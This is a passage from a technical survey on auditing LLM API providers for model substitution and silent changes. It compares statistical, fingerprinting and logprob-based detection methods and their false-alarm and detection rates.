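The gap widens when the provider swaps a smaller share of requests. At 5% instead of 10%, the simple formula's estimate doubles to 143 queries, but the counting test needs about 1,750. As the swapped share ρ shrinks, the number of queries needed grows roughly with 1/ρ if the honest model produces tells extremely rarely, and with 1/ρ² if it produces them often.

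If the substitute's answers are odd enough to meet a stricter definition of a tell, the auditor can return to the cheaper rule of flagging the provider after a single tell. The auditor must then show that honest answers almost never meet that definition. For 72 queries and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the honest tell rate must be below 0.05/72, or about 0.07%. If N reference answers contain no tells, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is about 3/N, so the auditor needs about 4,300 reference answers without a tell.

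### The 2025 case against software checks

Cai and colleagues write the null hypothesis of an honest provider as

P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for all prompts x and answers y

where P_spec is the output distribution of the advertised model and P_actual that of the endpoint. Even a provider that swaps one request in a million violates it, so no realistic number of queries can prove it. Passing a test can at most put a limit on the share that the provider swaps.

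Researchers tested how partial substitution affects the MMD test by mixing answers from the original and 8-bit versions of two Llama models, each with 70 billion weights. They varied the 8-bit share from 0% to 100% in 20-point steps and ran 100 simulated audits at each step, using 25 Wikipedia prompts. At a 20% share, the test's power was about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, power was usually near 5% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version.

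The MMD test loses power quickly because it measures a squared distance. Mixing in a share ρ of substitute answers moves the output distribution only a fraction ρ of the way towards the substitute, so

MMD²(partial swap) = ρ² · MMD²(full swap)

At a 20% share, only 4% of the original signal is left.

Other checks on text did no better at detecting 8-bit weights. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, and the classifiers identified the version correctly between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. Comparing texts exactly at temperature 0 was too strict to be useful, because across 100 prompts no answer from the API services matched the one from a local copy of the same model.

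They also reported large MMD distances for Together AI, which they considered a reputable host, and took this as evidence that differences in serving software cause false alarms. That is plausible, but they did not establish which weights Together AI was running, and the company had disclosed that it used quantization.

They concluded that no software method available to users worked in every setting and withstood a determined adversary, and they saw secure hardware as the most robust alternative. However, their mixing experiment used only one test and one of the subtlest substitutes, the same model with its weights stored at 8 bits. It did not cover sending some requests to a different model, which can save a reseller far more money.

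### IRIS: tells in random strings

IRIS, the method that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* introduced in July 2026, relies on the fact that language models are bad at producing random strings and that each model is bad at it in its own way. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor asks the claimed model and a library of possible substitutes for random digits or bits.
2. A classifier learns to tell the models apart from 179 measurements of each answer, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs of repeated symbols are. An answer counts as a tell if the classifier considers it unlikely enough to come from the claimed model.
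3. The auditor uses the measured tell rates to calculate the number of queries, and fixes that number and the threshold before contacting the suspect endpoint.
4. The auditor sends the queries and counts the tells.

The count also gives an estimate of the share that the provider swaps. If f is the endpoint's tell rate, a the rate for honest answers and q the rate for the substitute, then

ρ ≈ (f − a) / (q − a)

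If a is 5% and q is 42%, an endpoint with tells in 15% of its answers is swapping about 27% of requests. An auditor who does not know the substitute can set q to 100% to get a minimum of about 11%.

In the main test, the researchers collected answers from 17 models through OpenRouter and simulated a provider that mixed them. With 80 queries, average power (the chance of detecting the substitution) was 30% when the provider swapped 10% of requests, 67% at 20% and 85% at 30%. When the researchers left the actual substitute out of the library, power was still 78% with 30% of requests swapped.

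These averages cover only 218 of the 272 possible pairs of claimed model and substitute. The researchers excluded the other 54 because the substitute produced too few extra tells. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, the kind of pair a cautious provider would choose.

The false-alarm rate averaged 1.7%, but it exceeded 5% for about one pair in thirteen and reached 56% for the worst pair. A more careful statistical test lowered the average to 0.65% and the worst case to 39%, but it also lowered power from 85% to 78% when 30% of requests were swapped. An honest reseller of the worst-affected model would face the worst-case rate even though the average is low.

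The planned number of queries was often too low. In a separate test, the researchers calculated that detecting swaps in 30% of requests with 90% power would take 112 queries on average. Actual power averaged 73%, and only 18% of the pairs reached 90%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to small calibration samples of about 33 answers per pair.

The calculation also assumes that the provider decides separately for each request whether to swap the model. A provider that switches models at busy hours swaps long runs of requests, and a quick audit can miss them. In a simulation with one pair of models and 30% of requests swapped, power fell from 100% to 77% when the runs averaged 16 requests. Spreading the queries over several days reduces this risk.

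IRIS did less well in an outside test. *KBF*, which proposes a competing method, found that IRIS wrongly flagged 4 of 16 endpoints that served the claimed model. In further tests that varied the system prompt, the temperature and the use of added documents, IRIS raised 6 false alarms in 30 trials, compared with 29 for the MMD test, and caught 48 of 60 full substitutions. For partial substitution, KBF reached 95% power only when the provider swapped at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the substitute.

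### Honest settings as a set of null hypotheses

IRIS can also detect differences between hosts of the same model. Its developers compared pairs of hosts for three open-weight models, and 14 of the 15 pairs gave distinguishable answers. Two hosts of Mistral Nemo were almost perfectly distinguishable even though both advertised 8-bit weights. An auditor who used one of them as the reference would probably accuse the other of substituting the model.

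*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, addresses this problem for open-weight models. Honest hosts choose different temperatures. Some also add a default system prompt, apply penalties that lower the scores of tokens already used, or truncate the distribution by discarding unlikely tokens before sampling, for example all but the 20 most likely. Each combination gives the same weights a different output distribution. The auditor doesn't know which legitimate configuration a host uses, so the method uses a composite null hypothesis that covers all of them, and the false-alarm rate has to stay low for each. A simple test needs a very high threshold to achieve this, and then misses most partial substitution.

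The method avoids much of this loss because honest settings and partial substitution affect a host's answers differently. A higher temperature makes all the answers somewhat less probable under the claimed model, while partial substitution adds a few very improbable answers and leaves most unchanged. The auditor can therefore correct for the general shift and then look for outliers.

### Scoring unusually unlikely answers

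The auditor first runs each returned answer through a local copy of the claimed model. A token's surprisal, s, is its logprob with the sign reversed. The model's probabilities also determine the average surprisal H and the variance σ² to expect at each position. The score of an answer is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where both sums run over its tokens. A score near 0 is typical, and one above 3 is very unusual.

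For example, suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. The model's answers contain the less likely token six times on average. An answer with exactly six scores 0, and one with 13 scores 3.2.

Next, the auditor finds the temperature between 0.30 and 1.80 that brings the sum of all the answers' scores closest to zero. If a host uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, nearly every answer looks too surprising at first. Raising the temperature in the calculation makes unlikely tokens less surprising and removes this overall shift. A few swapped answers barely change the fitted temperature. In one test, a 10% swap moved it only from 0.50 to 0.57, and the swapped answers could still stand out.

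Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares this count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that each configuration exceeds in at most 5% of simulated audits, and uses the highest of these counts. For 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8. The legitimate configurations include lower-precision weights, so the method is not designed to detect quantization.

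Whether an honest host passes can depend on the choice of configurations. When the researchers left out the penalties, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. An earlier study by the same team had found that this endpoint applies a penalty by default.

### False alarms and detection rates

The researchers tested the method on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They used short answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and long answers of up to 400 tokens with each host's default settings. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 endpoints they classed as honest. They based this label on the hosts' descriptions and a brief temperature check, so the figure is reliable only if the hosts described their weights truthfully.

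The table shows power when the provider swaps 10% of requests and the auditor sends 200.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
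| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The method almost always caught models from another family. The hardest model to catch was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the detection rate for the version served by another host to 62% with short answers and 93% with long ones. But it made no difference for long answers from the developer's own version, which the test caught at most 7% of the time even when the provider swapped a quarter of requests. Both versions carry the same model name, so detection seems to depend on the substitute's serving settings as well as its weights.

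Swaps are harder to detect when they affect a smaller share of requests. When 5% of requests were swapped, a test using 200 requests detected swaps to the previous release at most 19% of the time and swaps to models from another family 54% to 96% of the time.

The method also flagged a host that adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The host had disclosed the prompt, so this was not model substitution, but an auditor would have to read the host's documentation to know that.

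An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. At that price, a customer could check an endpoint every week, provided the claimed model's weights are public.

### Partial substitution of closed models

For closed models, an auditor can look for questions that the claimed model answers correctly and cheaper models get wrong. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose 25 such questions each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They simulated audits in which a reseller answered every question five times, and compared the reseller's accuracy with the official API's.

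The test detected a reseller that swapped 10% of Opus 5 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 in 94% of simulations, and a 10% swap from Astra to Haiku in 47%. It never detected a 10% swap from Astra to the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and it detected a 25% swap in only 4% of simulations. These rates are optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same substitutes. A reseller that buys Astra at the list price and sends one request in ten to Luna could therefore keep its margin of almost 10% and pass this test.

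The 2026 results narrow Cai and colleagues' conclusion. A few hundred ordinary-looking requests can now reveal that a provider is sending 10% of requests to an unrelated model, often with few false alarms, but a close relative of the claimed model can still go unnoticed. The results also depend on the provider treating test queries it recognizes the same way as its customers' requests.

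## Identifying a model from its answers to chosen prompts

An auditor can choose questions that distinguish models much better than ordinary prompts do. The most obvious question asks for the model's name.

### Asking a model its name

Models often get their own names wrong. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each. Of the answers, 8% named the exact model, 56% named only the right series, family or developer, and 36% were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini all ten times.

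A model produces its name like any other text, from patterns in its training data and the instructions in its prompt. Many developers train on text that other companies' models wrote, and that text can include those models' names. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can also introduce the stronger model's name. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports that a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave many Claude-related answers.

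When a model misidentifies itself, that is weak evidence of substitution. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of 27 models misidentified themselves. It compared the models' outputs and attributed the errors to hallucination rather than reuse of another company's model. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

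A correct name is also weak evidence, because a reseller can put any name in a hidden system prompt. In the test by Yan and colleagues, an endpoint that correctly called itself Claude Sonnet 5 would have answered differently from the real model. An auditor should therefore compare the name with the one the reference gives, and treat it as one answer among many.

### LLMmap and the list of known models

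Identification picks the best match from a list of known models, whereas equality testing checks only whether an endpoint matches the claimed model.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) designed LLMmap, the tool that the shadow API study used for its fingerprints, to identify which model runs inside an application. They looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that one model answers consistently under different system prompts and settings. From about 50 candidates, they selected eight that worked well together. The candidates included harmful requests, which each model refuses in its own typical wording, and garbled text that mixes languages. Another candidate was "Who created you?", because even a false answer helps if it is typical of one model. For example, Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium called itself Phi.

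LLMmap processes the answers in three steps:

1. An embedding model converts each question and each answer into a vector of 1,024 numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors.
2. A small neural network combines the eight pairs of vectors.
3. The network either picks one of 42 known models or produces a signature, which the software compares with a database of signatures.

The researchers trained the network on answers from each model under 75 configurations and tested it on other configurations. The version that picks from the list was right 95.3% of the time. The signature version was right 91% of the time for models used in training and 81% for models added to the database later. A separate classifier for recognizing models missing from the database was right about 82% of the time. LLMmap was least accurate on near-identical models. It identified Llama-3-70B-Instruct only about 85%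 of the time, mainly because it confused the model with fine-tuned versions such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B.

LLMmap has more difficulty with newer models. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) put the eight questions to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash three times each and could not tell the two apart by the style of their refusals, the format of their answers or the names they gave. *KBF* reports that after 16 newer models were added to LLMmap's database, LLMmap matched five of the 16 genuine endpoints to the wrong model. The low false-alarm rate that the shadow API study measured for LLMmap may therefore not hold for other models.

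### Identification from one-word answers

Even trivial questions can distinguish models if the auditor words them well. Yan and colleagues gave four models a list of six animals and asked which was the most iconic symbol of Africa. All four chose the lion in all 20 tries. When the models were told simply to choose one African animal, GPT-5.6 Luna always chose the giraffe, Claude Sonnet 5 usually the elephant, Gemini 3.7 Flash usually the zebra and Kimi K2.6 always the lion. With ten multiple-choice questions of this kind, the researchers correctly identified the model 99% of the time from among 25 candidates.

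Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used 96 requests such as "Name a bird. Reply with one word only." He counted how often each of 94 models gave each answer over eight tries. To identify an endpoint, he calculated a score for every model m:

score(m) = Σ log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1·V)]

The sum runs over the endpoint's answers. For each answer, n is the number of times model m gave it, N is the number of times Parikh asked model m the question, and V is roughly the number of different answers to that question across all the models. The model with the highest score is the best match. Suppose V is 20 and the endpoint answers "petrichor" when asked to name a smell. A model that gave this answer in six of eight tries gets 6.1/10 = 0.61, and a model that never gave it gets 0.1/10 = 0.01, so this answer makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second.

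Ten answers identified the right model 54.5% of the time, and 40 did so 92.5% of the time. Parikh then audited 96 endpoints of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they claimed. He also ran an equality test, comparing each endpoint with other hosts of the same model. It flagged 22 endpoints, including 18 that had matched the claimed model. Those 18 probably served the right model but differed from other hosts in another way, such as whether reasoning was on.

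The clearest mismatch was an endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, while Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 models as a match. When asked its name, the endpoint answered Gemma 4 in two of three tries, while answers from two other Maverick hosts named Llama and Meta every time. The billed token counts also pointed to Gemma 4. Models split text into tokens differently, and the endpoint billed three test messages as 20, 43 and 24 input tokens. Gemma 4 hosts billed the same counts, while other Maverick hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it served Meta's official 8-bit release but did not address the token counts. Six days after Parikh reported the finding, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

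The other three mismatches are less clear. An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2, but so did other hosts' K2.5 endpoints once Parikh turned off their reasoning, so the host had probably changed a setting. The other two cases are unresolved, and one of them was the developer Mistral's own API. The method always picks one of its 94 models, even when the real one is not among them, so a mismatch does not reliably identify the substitute.

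### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting is an equality test that uses obscure facts for which the claimed model keeps giving the same answer while other models often give a different one. The boiling point of water is too widely known to distinguish most models, and for a sufficiently obscure compound, a model's answer changes from one try to the next. The answer can be wrong, as long as the claimed model repeats it.

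*KBF* describes the procedure:

1. **Generate questions.** The auditor asks the reference for specialist facts with numerical answers in 15 fields, including chemistry, astronomy and programming, and turns them into short questions. One asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which GPT-5.4 gives as 126°C.
2. **Filter them.** The auditor drops questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. The auditor then asks the reference the rest several times, at different temperatures, and keeps those with stable answers. For boiling points, answers within 3°C of each other count as the same.
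3. **Measure the reference's own noise.** The auditor asks the reference the remaining questions again and counts how often it departs from its stored answers. From this count, the auditor calculates p₀, a 99% upper confidence bound on the reference's mismatch rate.
4. **Test the endpoint.** The auditor asks the endpoint the same questions and counts k mismatches among n usable answers. The test raises an alarm if an endpoint with a mismatch rate of p₀ would produce k or more mismatches less than 5% of the time.

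For Claude Opus 4.6, the reference's answers differed from its stored ones on 4.3% of 681 questions. This makes p₀ about 6.4%, so an endpoint fails if its answers differ from the stored ones on roughly 8% or more of the questions.

The researchers tested each of 16 endpoints from eight model families as a substitute for every other, 240 pairs in all. The test caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier than the claimed model, including 12 within a family. It missed 13 of the 85 substitutions by a model in a higher price tier. GPT-4.1 nano was the claimed model in ten of those misses, probably because stronger models can recall most of the facts at the limit of what it can recall.

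None of the 16 genuine endpoints raised a false alarm. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. A second round with 28 endpoints also produced no false alarms, which lowers that limit to about 7%.

The method also tolerated changes in settings. In the 30 trials with changed settings that also tested IRIS, it raised no false alarms and caught all 60 substitutions. LLMmap raised 19 false alarms and caught 46 of the substitutions. But a system prompt that asked for approximate answers made a genuine Kimi K2 endpoint fail the test.

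*KBF* treats quantization of the same weights as legitimate variation, so its method is not meant to detect it. None of the nine hosts serving 8-bit or 4-bit versions failed the test. A pass therefore does not verify the advertised precision. A more sensitive question-by-question comparison did distinguish three of five GLM-4.7 hosts from the full-precision reference.

An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.24, and one of GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67. Preparing reusable questions for six flagship models cost another $7.07 in total.

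The researchers also tested 42 endpoints on 11 reseller platforms, and 12 failed. Ten of those were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the audit. Seven platforms sold each model at two prices. The cheaper version of Opus failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. The shadow API study found no link between price and lost accuracy across services, but within a single platform the cheaper offer may still be riskier.

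### Tool choices when the API returns actions

Tests on text can wrongly indicate a substitution when an honest provider adds its own system prompt, because the prompt changes the probability of every word in the answer even though the weights are the same. These tests also don't work on some APIs for agents, which call outside software to complete tasks, because those APIs return only the tool call and no text to compare.

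Wang and colleagues designed AgentProv to compare models' tool choices. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job. For the request "Schedule a team sync for Thursday at 2pm", the tools include create_event, schedule_meeting and add_event, all with the same description. Different models tend to choose different tools. The auditor shuffles the order of the tools each time so that a tendency to pick the first one does not distort the result.

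A full test uses 20 such tasks and repeats each one 50 times. The auditor sums the squared differences between how often the reference and the endpoint choose each tool. This sum equals the MMD with exact matching, up to a constant factor. The auditor then sets the threshold with a permutation test that shuffles labels only within each task.

AgentProv told all 36 open-weight models apart, as the MMD and rank tests had. It also separated nine closed OpenAI models from one another and found no difference between OpenAI's API and OpenRouter for any of them.

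The advantage over text tests appeared when the researchers kept the weights of five small models fixed and changed only the system prompt:

| Added system prompt | MMD test | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 50 tokens of customer-service instructions | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

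Every alarm in this table is a false alarm. AgentProv's overall false-alarm rate was one in 15, or 7%, though with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 28%. In a separate test, standard instructions for an agent caused false alarms for two of six models.

Added prompts are common enough to matter. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% reported an input length that did not match the official template, and that some endpoints were adding hidden text. They then compared nine endpoints with local copies of the claimed models. The MMD test flagged eight, the rank test seven and AgentProv two. Hidden prompts could explain many of the extra alarms, but AgentProv could also have missed real changes. In a test of 4-bit versions of two models, it flagged only one, while the MMD and rank tests each flagged both.

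AgentProv is weak against partial substitution. When the researchers mixed GPT-4o-mini into an endpoint sold as GPT-4o, the test detected the swap at 60% of requests but not at 50%. They argue that having to serve the real model so often limits the benefit of cheating. But a reseller could still save nearly half its costs by sending half its requests to a much cheaper model.

### Comparing the methods

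| Method | What it can tell apart | Cost of an audit | New questions | Effect of changed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Known models, but often not close relatives | 8 requests | Require retraining the classifier | 19 false alarms in 30 trials |
| One-word answers | Known models, and sometimes reasoning settings | About 7 cents | Require new answers from every known model | System prompts lower accuracy by 6 to 16 points |
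| Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting | The claimed model from others, but not its quantized versions | $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra | The reference generates them | No false alarms in 30 trials |
| AgentProv | The claimed model from others, and some 4-bit versions | 1,000 requests, under $1 | The auditor writes new tool tasks | 1 false alarm in 15 trials |

The trials in the last column used different models and settings, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Nobody has yet tested knowledge-boundary fingerprinting and AgentProv on the same endpoints. Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting has the strongest published results for a closed model bought from a reseller. AgentProv is more useful when an API returns only actions. Tests that use one-word answers are cheap enough to run on many endpoints, and they can suggest which model an endpoint is serving in place of the advertised one.

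Changing the questions can defeat a provider's countermeasures. Pasquini and colleagues tested a defense that detected answers containing refusals or a model's name and replaced them with another model's answers. The defense more than halved LLMmap's accuracy, but a different set of questions restored it. A provider can also train a substitute to imitate the expected answers. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 tasks. The small model passed the test on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones.

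Knowledge-boundary questions are easy to disguise. When the researchers had a cheap model rewrite them as everyday questions and sent them one at a time, the test still caught all ten substitutions they tried. An auditor also has to replace questions when the reference model changes. All 16 references still matched their stored answers after seven weeks. After almost six months, the researchers retested 11, and one, GLM-5, gave different answers to 16.5% of its questions, up from 4.2%. An auditor still using the old answers would have wrongly accused an honest GLM-5 reseller of substitution.

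## Watching one endpoint for changes over time

An auditor can also compare an endpoint's current answers with answers collected earlier, such as last month. This requires neither the weights nor a second seller, so it works for closed models. But it won't detect a host that has served an undisclosed 4-bit version since its first day, because the endpoint will look stable.

Regular checks have to be cheap. DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that can monitor one endpoint for 14 cents a year.

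### Averaging the logprobs of a single token

Log probability tracking sends the same prompt, the letter "x", again and again. Each request asks for one token of output and the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. Sampling adds no noise to these logprobs, but rounding does, so the auditor compares averages:

1. Collect ten responses from each of the two dates.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest logprob on that list, because its true value cannot be higher.
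3. Average each token's logprob separately for each date.
4. Compute S, the average absolute difference between the two dates across all n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σ |a_old − a_new|

5. Use a permutation test to check whether S is larger than random regroupings of the 20 responses would normally produce.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.40, −1.50 and −2.60 on the first date and −0.46, −1.38 and −2.72 on the second. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.12, so their average, S, is 0.10. If random regroupings rarely give an S above 0.05, the auditor can conclude that something changed, even though the most likely token's probability fell only from 67% to 63%. An auditor who only counted how often that token appeared would need about 2,300 answers from each date to detect the drop with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate.

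### How small a change the test can detect

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. Each kind of change ranges from tiny to severe. They applied TinyChange to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights.

The table gives each test's AUC, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs are for a year of hourly monitoring at the prices the researchers used for GPT-4.1.

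| Test | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.670 | $146 |

The 14 cents pay for one request an hour, so a new sample of ten takes ten hours to collect.

The uncertainty ranges of the first two AUCs overlap, and log probability tracking has a clearer advantage on small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when only 0.1% of the weights were missing. The algebra questions reached that AUC when about 6% were missing, and the MMD test when 50% were. Log probability tracking could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

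Every test had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Both used the same low learning rate, but developers usually use a higher one for LoRA, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect.

TinyChange does not include quantization, and the researchers ran every version on the same type of GPU, with simulated traffic from other users. An endpoint that spreads requests over several types of GPU would be noisier.

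### Thirty-seven suspected changes on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's logprobs with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the live monitoring would have missed the smallest changes the test could detect in the laboratory.

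Even so, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, although smaller changes could have gone unreported. Open-weight models made up most of the sample and accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. The seven providers that served them also had a higher rate, averaging about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, against 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Azure together.

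No provider confirmed any of these changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it regularly makes changes.

Comparing each day's responses only with the previous day's can miss a gradual change. If a provider moves its servers to a new version a few at a time over several weeks, no single day may stand out. An auditor can catch such a change by also comparing new responses with the original sample.

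### Which APIs still return logprobs

In the same study, 164 (23%) of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered a test request returned logprobs. These endpoints served many open-weight models, all the available xAI models and some OpenAI models.

Access to logprobs has become less common among leading closed models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*:

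| Models | Logprobs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 tokens |
| o1, GPT-5 | None |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Up to 5 tokens, in some configurations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 20 tokens |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| All Claude models | None |

The newest model in this list dates from March 2026, so it does not cover the flagship models of late 2026.

A provider can also make monitoring more expensive without removing logprobs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. At the prices above, that would raise the cost of hourly monitoring from $0.14 a year to at most about $1.70.

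Even one logprob per token can also help determine whether an API serves a descendant of a known model. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee tested 182 model variants and reached AUCs of 0.85 to 1.00 with that information, but their method failed without it.

### Near-ties in APIs that return only text

For the other endpoints, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called B3IT. It uses prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

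Take a prompt to which a model answers "yes" or "no", with equal scores for both. An update then raises the score of "yes" by 0.05. The effect on the answers depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | "Yes" before the update | "Yes" after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 62.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99.3% |

At a temperature of 1, an auditor would need about 25,000 answers from each date to notice the difference. At 0.01, a few answers are enough, because "no" almost disappears from them.

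The theory compares how far an update moves the answer probabilities with how much random sampling obscures the movement. For two tokens, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one answer is

p(1 − p) · (d / T)²

where p is the probability of the first token, d is the change in the gap between the two scores, and T is the temperature. Lowering T magnifies the effect of the update. But if one token was already ahead, a lower T also pushes p towards 0 or 1, and p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows. If the tokens are tied, p stays at one half and the ratio grows without limit. At T = 1, a tied prompt is only about 1.3 times as informative as one with a gap of 1 between the scores. At T = 0.1, it is about 5,500 times as informative. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version, which covers whole vocabularies and almost every small change to the weights.

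Rounding creates ties between scores that in theory should almost never be exactly equal, and numerical noise can reverse a very small gap. A near-tied prompt can therefore give varying answers even at temperature 0. This variation makes such prompts easy to find, although the same noise causes false alarms in other tests.

### Finding near-ties and watching them

The auditor sends thousands of one-token prompts to the endpoint, three times each at temperature 0, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers passes this filter 75% of the time. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, which costs less than half a cent per endpoint on average.

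Each later check samples three answers to each of the five prompts, 15 tokens in all. Even if the endpoint has not changed, three answers to an evenly tied prompt agree a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The answers agree within all five prompts by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The MMD test reached 0.61 at the same price and needed $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87, so it performs almost as well as log probability tracking without needing access to log probabilities.

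The researchers searched for near-ties on 131 inexpensive endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. An earlier search that included some more expensive models found near-ties for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API but, after almost 15,000 requests, none on Amazon's version. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor could not see the first token generated. This could be a serious obstacle to auditing reasoning models whose developers keep the reasoning private.

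A prompt that was near-tied on one endpoint was hardly more likely than other prompts to be near-tied on an endpoint serving a different model. Even when another host served the same model, the odds were only 2.4 times as high as for other prompts. An auditor therefore has to find new prompts for each endpoint, and often again after the endpoint changes.

The auditor should also keep the temperature setting fixed. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports that near-ties appear at a different rate at a temperature of exactly 0 than at temperatures just above it, but offers no firm explanation.

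In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many weights.

### Why frequent testing needs stricter thresholds

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would wrongly flag an unchanged endpoint about 438 times a year. To avoid this, the live search using log probability tracking set a threshold of 12 standard deviations, and the one using B3IT counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

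*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests every few hours, using the same prompts for every model. The system compares the answers with a baseline from a fixed starting date and combines the results over time using e-values, a measure of evidence designed for repeated tests with no planned end. After an alarm, the latest answers become the new baseline.

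The researchers tried five kinds of change on a server they controlled: a different model family, a newer version, different serving software, 8-bit weights and a lower temperature. The system detected the first four at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They ran only a few examples, so these results do not establish a detection rate.

### What an alarm means

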